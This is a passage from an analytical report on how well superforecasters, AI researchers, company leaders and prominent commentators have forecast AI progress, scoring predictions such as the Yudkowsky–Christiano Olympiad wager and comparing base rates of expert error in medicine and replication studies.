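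Revenue is a useful check on the benchmarks. Developers can train a model on problems that resemble a test, which may raise its score without making it much more useful, but customers wouldn't keep paying just because the score was higher. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, so inflated test scores can't fully explain why their forecasts were too low.

### How the panel changed its mind

By spring 2026, superforecasters had moved further than experts. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's likely impact by 2040. It used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports these averages:

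| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17. On some other questions the superforecasters now expected progress sooner than the experts did, so the view that superforecasters are the sceptics on AI relies on an old survey. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, both assuming that it arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely.

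Good forecasters update often, but a large revision also means that the earlier forecast was poor. A panellist who had expected rapid progress in 2025 would have had little reason to revise their forecast. The revised forecasts soon looked too low as well. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its measurements. The model had an 80% success rate on tasks of just over three hours. The panel's median forecasts for the end of December were only 20 to 25 minutes longer.

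### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has the longest record, starting with its 2016 survey of 352 experts. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* jokingly credits them with being the only people who predicted the AI revolution, and they did foresee a good deal. At a time when no system could reliably write a coherent page, their combined forecast was that AI would write good high-school essays by 2026. Even this was about three years too late, since ChatGPT was writing students' essays by the end of 2022. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, and likewise that it could fine-tune a language model without help, but AI agents can already do both.

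Between 2016 and 2023, the researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether they were learning from events or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 forecast fits that habit, since 2047 was 24 years away, but the habit does not explain why the 2016 forecast was 45 years away. Learning is the better explanation, although the milestones suggest that the researchers learned too slowly.

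Researchers' largest known forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

A median date is the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance, so a 28-year error is less bad than it sounds. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a 2054 median implies about a 5% chance by the end of 2026. The table applies the same assumption to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which asked 277 experts whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Problem. The last row comes from Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

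| Forecasters | Date | Forecast | Implied chance by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 5% |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 8% |
| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% in 2026 | 5% |

If people expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, the first two figures should be lower. Even so, events with a 5% chance do happen, and this one success favors someone who gave it 50% over someone who gave it 5% by a likelihood ratio of only 10. Few people gave it 50%, though Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the exceptions. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027, because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026, so the gap was clearly much narrower than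 he had thought, at least in mathematics.

### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public against roughly 18 months of AI progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

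The rule is imprecise for longer forecasts. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. If leaders' predictions come true up to a year late, that would happen by the end of 2028. If they take up to three times as long as predicted, it could be late 2033. We can't tell from leaders' six-month predictions which version is right, because a six-month prediction that takes three times as long is also a year late. The difference matters a great deal to anyone preparing for a takeoff.

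Company leaders have also missed some dates. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had marked five predictions as settled, four of them as wrong. Three of those four came from company leaders. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so these are probably worse than the leaders' average. Even so, a reader who took every date literally would often have been wrong.

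The LEAP panel was much more cautious than the leaders, but one widely quoted figure makes its view seem more precisely known than it is. The survey described a "rapid" progress scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days. It asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

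*AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts Todd examined. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Todd says that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, a figure from the team's own review. At that pace, an event placed 24 months after publication would take 27 to 34 months. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

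A scenario is harder to score than a set of probabilities. *AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so a world that runs somewhat behind the scenario may be close to what they expected. The scenario also makes many predictions at once, and some can fail while others succeed. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds its technical forecasts roughly on track, but notes that its prediction that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026 failed. The scenario's early years are also its least controversial part. Most of its critics accepted that AI would improve at programming in 2026 but doubted that this would lead to a takeoff, which the scenario's success so far doesn't test.

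Todd's comparison is informal and can't establish a ranking. The groups answered different questions at different times, and company leaders mostly spoke in interviews without giving probabilities. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he was also one of the forecasters. But he did report his own worst misses, and his main finding, that nearly all the forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were too low, doesn't depend on the ranking. Those forecasts came from several groups, so this pattern would be unlikely if he had picked examples to suit his argument.

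### Economic effects

Forecasters who expected little change were more accurate about the wider economy. Todd writes that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. His median forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

Other economic forecasts cannot be judged yet. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which means by 2030 at the latest. The median LEAP expert still expected white-collar employment to grow by 2030, but by 2% rather than the 6.8% that the past trend implied.

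Predicting how quickly people adopt a technology takes different knowledge from predicting its abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster gives a median forecast of 2.2% for driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the experts' median was 7.3%. He extended a trend of roughly doubling each year and worried that regulators might react to an accident. If the experts' forecast proves too high, it may be because they thought more about what the cars can do than about what cities will allow.

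Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Someone's accurate forecasts of benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that their economic forecasts are right.

### Why did almost everyone expect too little?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere have failed on it year after year, whether used by human superforecasters or AI systems. He reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain.

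The forecasters have a better case than their many misses suggest. Suppose the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were reasonable. The chance of all four happening was about one in 32,000 if the outcomes were independent, but it could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome, if a single trend decided them all. For the experts, the chance was one in 500 if the outcomes were independent and up to 8.6% if a single trend decided them. In the single-trend case, the experts were unlucky and the superforecasters very unlucky, but neither result is astonishing.

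Bad luck explains the later rounds less well. By late 2025, forecasters could see that the 2022 forecasts had been too low, yet the panel's programming forecasts that winter were too low again. Within weeks, AI had nearly reached the time horizons the panel forecast for the end of 2026. Forecasters then put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem at only 5% for the year in which it solved one.

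*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests that people who practise on short-term questions learn that things usually change more slowly than expected, and that this rule may mislead them over longer periods. That could explain why superforecasters were further off than experts in 2022. But superforecasters also expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, which is the opposite of the error this rule would produce. The experts and the public also underestimated AI, though they hadn't trained on geopolitical questions.

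A shared error about the trend fits more of the evidence. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older, slower rate, and that he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. This is sensible when both trends are plausible, but it guarantees an error whichever one continues. If many forecasters did the same, their forecasts would all have been too low when the faster trend held.

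Todd also misjudged the shape of the trend. When a score is low and progress is steady, the score tends to double over equal periods, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in one period, and expects two more points in each later period, will predict 12% five periods after the start. Doubling gives 64%, although growth must slow as the score nears 100%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is only one case, but it is what we would expect if a few errors about the trend had caused most of the misses. The error about mathematics seems to have been partly separate, since Todd had also doubted that AI would have new ideas.

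Some people with long timelines did not make this error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away, differs from the *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland mainly over how much can be inferred from benchmarks about progress towards it. High scores are much weaker evidence against a sceptic who expected them and thought they would matter little than against one who predicted low scores.

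If one error explains most of the misses, then researchers, superforecasters and the public were not three independent sources of evidence for slow progress. In that case, the minority who expected faster progress were right to discount the size of the majority, but they deserve credit for one or two successes rather than dozens. Another test will come in 2030, when the institute scores the tournament's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes is 9 times as likely under the experts' estimate as under the superforecasters', while a no is only 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

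## How have the best-known people in the AI dispute done as forecasters?

Most readers follow the AI dispute through a few prominent people, whose records may differ from those of their groups. Scoring a person fairly requires their original words, the date, the probability they gave and the outcome. It also requires checking whether the claim bears on takeoff or alignment, because someone can forecast other things well and have no record on either. The table applies these criteria to the clearest claims by six people.

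| Who and when | Claim | Stated probability | Result | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | "Completely obvious" | Wrong at five years, partly right at ten | Neither |
| LeCun, 2023 | Nobody sensible will use the present type of language model in 2028 | None | Open, but looks wrong | Takeoff, indirectly |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Wrong about progress, better on the limits of scale | Takeoff, indirectly |
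| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 | None | Wrong | Neither |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His team's AI will surpass humans by 2020 | None | Wrong | Takeoff, indirectly |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A small team with little computing power will set off a sudden takeoff | None | Open, but wrong so far about computing power | Takeoff |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | AI will be able to win Olympiad gold by 2025 | At least 16% | Happened | Takeoff, weakly |
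| Christiano, 2021 | The same | 8% | Happened | Takeoff, weakly |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Language models will become chatbots and then agents by 2026 | None | Right | Takeoff, indirectly |

Only Yudkowsky and Christiano gave numbers, both for the same event, and none of these claims is mainly about alignment.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down.

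The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected, including Bengio. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton's expertise covers whether AI can read scans, but whether hospitals will need fewer radiologists also depends on regulators, insurers and the rest of the job. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time.

The advice was bad. The number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to a count that AI Forecast Ledger cites. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that they were still in demand in November 2026. Even a perfect AI might not have replaced them, because the US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

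AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's forecast as missed because the radiology workforce grew, but that growth tests his advice to stop training radiologists. He predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and it did not. Gans notes that even in 2025 most radiology models could detect only one finding in one type of image.

The ten-year version of Hinton's forecast has done better. In September 2026, a model that recognises 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs outscored 23 of 26 radiologists on CT scans from 300 patients, according to *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻. The other three radiologists, all senior, did slightly better than the model. The test covered only one type of scan, and radiologists normally also know a patient's history and test results. A year earlier, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult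 cases from several types of imaging. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and the best AI model 30%, though the models were general-purpose chatbots that are now out of date. Hinton was roughly right about abdominal CT after ten years, but nobody has shown that he was right about radiology as a whole.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That describes his prediction fairly but doesn't justify the phrase "completely obvious". If he meant a 95% chance within five years, his Brier score was 0.90. If his remark about ten years lowered that probability to 70%, his score was 0.49. Both are far worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50%.

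Hinton's great success was to keep working on neural networks in the 1990s and early 2000s, when they were out of favour in machine learning, as Mitchell recounts in *Machine Learning*. This shows excellent judgement about a research method, but he attached no date or probability to that judgement. It also doesn't help a reader choose between him and LeCun, who backed neural networks too. Someone asked in an online forum, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton*, and could offer only one example, his remark about radiologists. Hinton therefore has almost no forecasting record to support or undermine his estimate of a 10% to 20% risk of extinction.

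### LeCun and Marcus on language models

LeCun was also early to promote self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts. He was right about the method, which language models use, but wrong about where it would work first. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he hadn't expected it to succeed mainly with text. He had spent at least ten years trying to make it work for video, which turned out to be much harder.

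LeCun's most specific forecast comes from a talk in May 2023. According to one listener's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he predicted that in five years "no one in their right mind" would use autoregressive language models, which write text one piece at a time. That deadline is May 2028, but in 2026 these models were earning their developers even more than superforecasters had expected. The notes also include a successful forecast that these models would revolutionise software engineering. He also said that nobody could make them factual or non-toxic, which bears on alignment, but he gave no standard for judging this claim.

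LeCun's reason was that errors build up. If a model has a chance e of going irretrievably wrong at each step, the chance that an answer of n steps stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance that every step is correct is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. The formula assumes that a model can't notice its mistakes and go back. According to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), an experimental language model wrote full proofs for difficult competition problems in July 2025, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Long chains of reasoning evidently don't fail as quickly as the formula implies.

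LeCun could reply, as he says in the 2026 interview, that systems which generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). By that definition, his forecast could come true in 2028 even if everyone is using direct descendants of today's chatbots. Some of his other statements are even harder to score. For example, Columbia Engineering quotes him saying that existing systems understand the world less well than a housecat, which is hard to judge because there is no agreed test.

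The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, argued in his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger neural networks alone wouldn't reason reliably, and that AI needed to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. The title was badly wrong as a forecast that progress would stall. His narrower point about scale has done better, because developers now also train models specifically to reason and give them more time to work on each answer. World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* presents his view that the industry is quietly abandoning the idea that scale is enough.

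Marcus's case for symbols looks weaker. In 2024, two Google systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that software can check, solved three, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. A year later, language models writing in ordinary English solved five. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) cautions that all five were easier than AlphaProof's hardest success, so the comparison doesn't show that language models had overtaken it. But they did reason to a high standard without a formal language. At least one of Marcus's claims will get a clear result. In December 2024, he bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI wouldn't be able to do eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027.

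### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was virtually certain to die from misaligned AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thought that many people were adopting this view because of who held it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He gave six examples:

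- In an essay that he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001, he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to build an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon take over the world.
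- In the early 2010s, he put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%, when Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had large gaps.
- In the mid-2010s, he relied on "coherence arguments", which infer how advanced AI will behave from theorems about rational choice. Later critics argued that the theorems imply little about this.
- As far as Garfinkel knew, he had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

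Only the nanotechnology and 2001 forecasts have clearly failed. The 2008 scenario is partly unresolved. Yudkowsky suggested that once an AI had nanotechnology, world output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and both have since been central to AI progress. But a takeoff that starts in a giant data centre could still be sudden. The early risk arguments and the coherence arguments aren't forecasts, so a reader has to judge the arguments themselves to decide whether Yudkowsky was overconfident about them, and people look at track records to avoid having to do that.

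Critics of Garfinkel's examples objected that the two clear failures were more than twenty years old. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and his website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. He had also described the 2001 dates as only a guess that depended heavily on funding. Some critics accepted Yudkowsky's later arguments and saw no reason for him to apologise for views he still held. They added that anyone could compile a similar list about another prominent figure. Garfinkel himself had called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better.

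After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded further that he had not properly weighed the mistakes against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and his part in inventing the arguments. He said that reading old documents had given him the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that he later picked the examples that came to mind. He thought he might drop the coherence example, and he limited his complaint about takeoff to the very high confidence some people had in the 2000s that it would be fast.

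Garfinkel still thought that the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He thought the nanotechnology forecast was much more serious than a school essay, because Yudkowsky had helped to found an organisation and spent years working on the danger. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about age, but not to the complaint about selection. The two failures also came from the same person within about two years and reflected the same expectation of rapid change, so they amount to little more than one miss. They are a good reason not to take Yudkowsky's near-certainty at face value, but they are very weak evidence about whether alignment is hard.

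### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky's best-documented forecast is much more restrained. He and Christiano disagree about takeoff, which Christiano has expected to be more gradual. In November 2021, they looked for a question they would answer differently and settled on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

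Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would be able to win gold under the usual time limits. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were competing for what Christiano called "epistemic credit". If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit, meaning that the odds in his favour would double, because his forecast of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If none did, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% chance he gave that outcome was 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

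In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that a language model had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold. People had been unsure whether the deadline was the contest or the end of the year. Christiano explained on the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest. He later confirmed that the market should resolve yes.

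AI Forecast Ledger records the result as a hit for Yudkowsky, though he put the chance of success at only 16%. His Brier score on this question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85. A reader who had found the two forecasts equally credible should now think there is a 67% chance that Yudkowsky's was the better one.

Luck affected the result too. Epoch AI notes that five of the 2025 problems were rated easy or medium, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The sixth was among the three hardest of that period, and neither language model solved it. A typical Olympiad has two hard problems, so the same models might well have missed gold in another year, in which case Christiano would have won. He had warned that gold was a noisy measure, because some problems that are hard for people are easy for machines. He was more confident in his forecast about the hardest problem, which was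 correct in 2025.

The wager is even weaker evidence about takeoff. The likelihood ratio of 2 compares two people's guesses about a mathematics contest. Comparing their theories of takeoff requires knowing how much more probable a gold medal was if a sudden takeoff is coming than if it isn't. Christiano said in advance that a win might raise his probability of a "hard" takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

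| Likelihood ratio in favour of a hard takeoff | New probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 31% |
| 1.2 | 34% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 2.3 | 50% |

A ratio near 1.2 seems more reasonable. Christiano said the question had little to do with the deeper disagreement, since few people had worked on proving theorems with AI and there was no trend to extend. One commenter guessed that most deep learning researchers would have gone higher than 16%. If so, many people who expected a gradual takeoff also thought gold was fairly likely. Another commenter said a win should raise Yudkowsky's standing relative to Christiano's by about 5%, not 100%, because neither had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

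Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a better test. Yudkowsky named events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. These could take decades to settle. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, to give him a chance to make extremely surprising predictions, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. People with opposite theories of takeoff can still expect nearly the same things until it begins.

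### Kokotajlo and the limits of technical foresight

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* has the best claim to foresight of any forecast in the table. He wrote this year-by-year scenario alone during a weekend workshop in 2021. Nardo reviewed its claims in December 2026 and found that the technical ones had mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents that can work in groups. He expected revenue by 2023 to cover training runs costing over $100 million, and the largest run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. He also foresaw that chatbots would talk about their feelings and that companies would shape what they say.

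Many of these successes follow from one assumption, that language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. But that assumption alone doesn't imply that models would reason in written notes, or that agents would come after chatbots, so he deserves credit for more than one success. It is hard to say how much credit, because he gave no probabilities. The scenario covers the years before a takeoff, so its accuracy doesn't show that a takeoff will follow.

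Kokotajlo did worse on politics and culture. He expected a surge in AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological systems, and AI censorship and personalised feeds that would sort people into bubbles. Nardo reports that the surge was smaller than Kokotajlo had feared and that the other changes didn't happen as he predicted. Kokotajlo has said he was "probably just wrong" about AI persuasion changing people's political views.

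Nardo argues that this pattern matters more now. Forecasters of AI capabilities succeeded largely by extending straight lines on graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. That method can't predict whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whether job losses will cause a political backlash, and Nardo thinks such events will increasingly determine how AI develops. Nardo says Kokotajlo's current team treats the political response as an outside input to its models and doesn't try to predict it.

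The evidence for this argument is thin. The failed predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* are nearly all about AI's power over public opinion, so they may come from a single mistake. *AI 2027* contains one more failed prediction, about China. Still, the experts Tetlock studied also found politics hard to predict, and a good record on AI capabilities is no evidence of skill at predicting politics. Kokotajlo's record is a reason to take seriously his forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two, but it gives little reason to prefer his view of how governments will react.

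### Originality and reliable probabilities

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders thought Garfinkel was asking the wrong question. They argued that people without embarrassing predictions have mostly made no large claims, so a mixed record comes with working on something new. In their view, a reader should defer to an original thinker about which ideas to take seriously, and worry less about the exact probabilities. They also warned that scoring people on their misses rewards those who keep quiet or repeat the consensus.

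Garfinkel replied that most people in his field already took the danger from AI seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. Having been the first to believe in the danger is little help with that, because someone may be first either because they notice what others miss or because they need less evidence. Pioneers can also become attached to their theories. He compared this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, whose inventor wouldn't necessarily be the best judge of whether it is true.

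Garfinkel's argument holds for anyone who needs a probability. Yudkowsky's early warnings are a good reason to read his arguments about misalignment, but a person can notice an important danger decades before others and still badly misjudge how likely it is.

The records of all six people are too short to correct for this. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had logged only 11 prominent forecasts about AI from all its forecasters, and five had been settled. Moving from even odds to 95% confidence that one of two people has the better probabilities requires a likelihood ratio of 19. Yudkowsky would need to win five independent bets like the one on the Olympiad to reach that. He and Christiano were looking for disagreements to bet on, and they agreed on only one bet.

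## How often are experts wrong and distinguished dissenters right?

Individual experts' track records on AI are too short to show which side is more reliable, so a reader may use base rates from other disputes. The rate at which expert majorities are wrong is easy to confuse with the rate at which credentialed minorities opposing them are right. The two rates are equal only when one side must be right, as when most doctors think a treatment works and a few think it doesn't. On most questions about AI, both sides can be wrong.

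Suppose most researchers expect AI to take more than ten years to go from human level to far beyond it, and a minority expects it to take less than one year. If, to use invented figures, the majority has a 50% chance of being right and the minority has 15%, with the other 35% going to something in between, then the minority is right in only 30% of the cases where the majority is wrong.

### Medical practices that failed a test

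Medicine has some of the most systematic counts of expert error, because researchers often test treatments that doctors already use. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

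Later counts were lower. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials*, covered 3,017 trials from three journals and found 396 reversals. That was 13% of all the trials, but 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. The other 1,373 tested new practices, which had no established use to reverse. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* found 64 reversals among cancer trials, 4% of all 1,542 trials but 13% of the 495 that tested established practices.

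One of the reversals concerned compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. Harmful side effects were more common with the stockings (5% versus 1%). The experts had a plausible mechanism and evidence from other patients, but they hadn't tested the stockings properly on people who had just had a stroke.

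These rates probably overstate how often doctors are wrong, because researchers have more reason to run an expensive trial when someone already doubts a practice. They have little reason to test, for example, whether a broken leg needs a cast. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or doctors used it outside trials, so some of the reversed practices may never have had majority support.

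A trial can also fail to detect a real benefit. One of the 396 reversals is breast screening for women in their forties, based on a trial in which women offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer. The result was consistent with anything from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more, so the trial didn't show that screening was useless. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals and were inconclusive on 28%, and the rest had no review.

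Even so, these studies come closest to a systematic count of successful dissent. Whether a treatment beats a lesser one is nearly a yes-or-no question, so each sound reversal vindicated those who had doubted the practice. If doubters prompted most of the trials, they were right between about 13% and 40% of the time. But a dissenter with a rival theory has to be right about more than these doubters, who claimed only that a practice didn't work.

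### Findings that failed to replicate

Large replication projects have found higher failure rates. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, published in 2026, reports attempts to repeat 274 positive results from 164 papers. Of those results, 55% held up, or 49% when each paper counted equally. The New York Times (2026) describes two earlier projects with lower rates. In one, 39% of 100 psychology papers held up, and in the other, fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments did.

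The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Across the thirteen definitions used in the 2026 paper, the share of successful replications ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the data and found that one original study and one repeat often provide too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded. After combining each original with its repeat and correcting for likely bias in the original, López-Nicolás still detected an effect in 59% to 81% of cases.

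These projects tested single published results, and most experts in a field have no opinion about most of its papers. The error rate for views that a large majority holds is probably much lower, but these projects didn't measure it. They are a better guide to how to treat one striking new paper about AI than to how often a survey of AI researchers will be wrong. A failed replication usually shows that an effect is absent or smaller than the original researchers thought, and it rarely vindicates anyone's alternative theory.

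### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known study of expert error about AI is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, and the two then compared the 62 they labelled expert with the 33 they labelled non-expert. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, and 34% of them fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, compared with 39% of non-experts' dates. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

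That conclusion, which people still repeat, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the database had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or a philosophical argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by occupation.

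| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people trying to build human-level AI seem to have expected it soonest, and people outside AI and futurism latest. This doesn't show that either group was more accurate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published, so the difference may have little to do with what each group knows.

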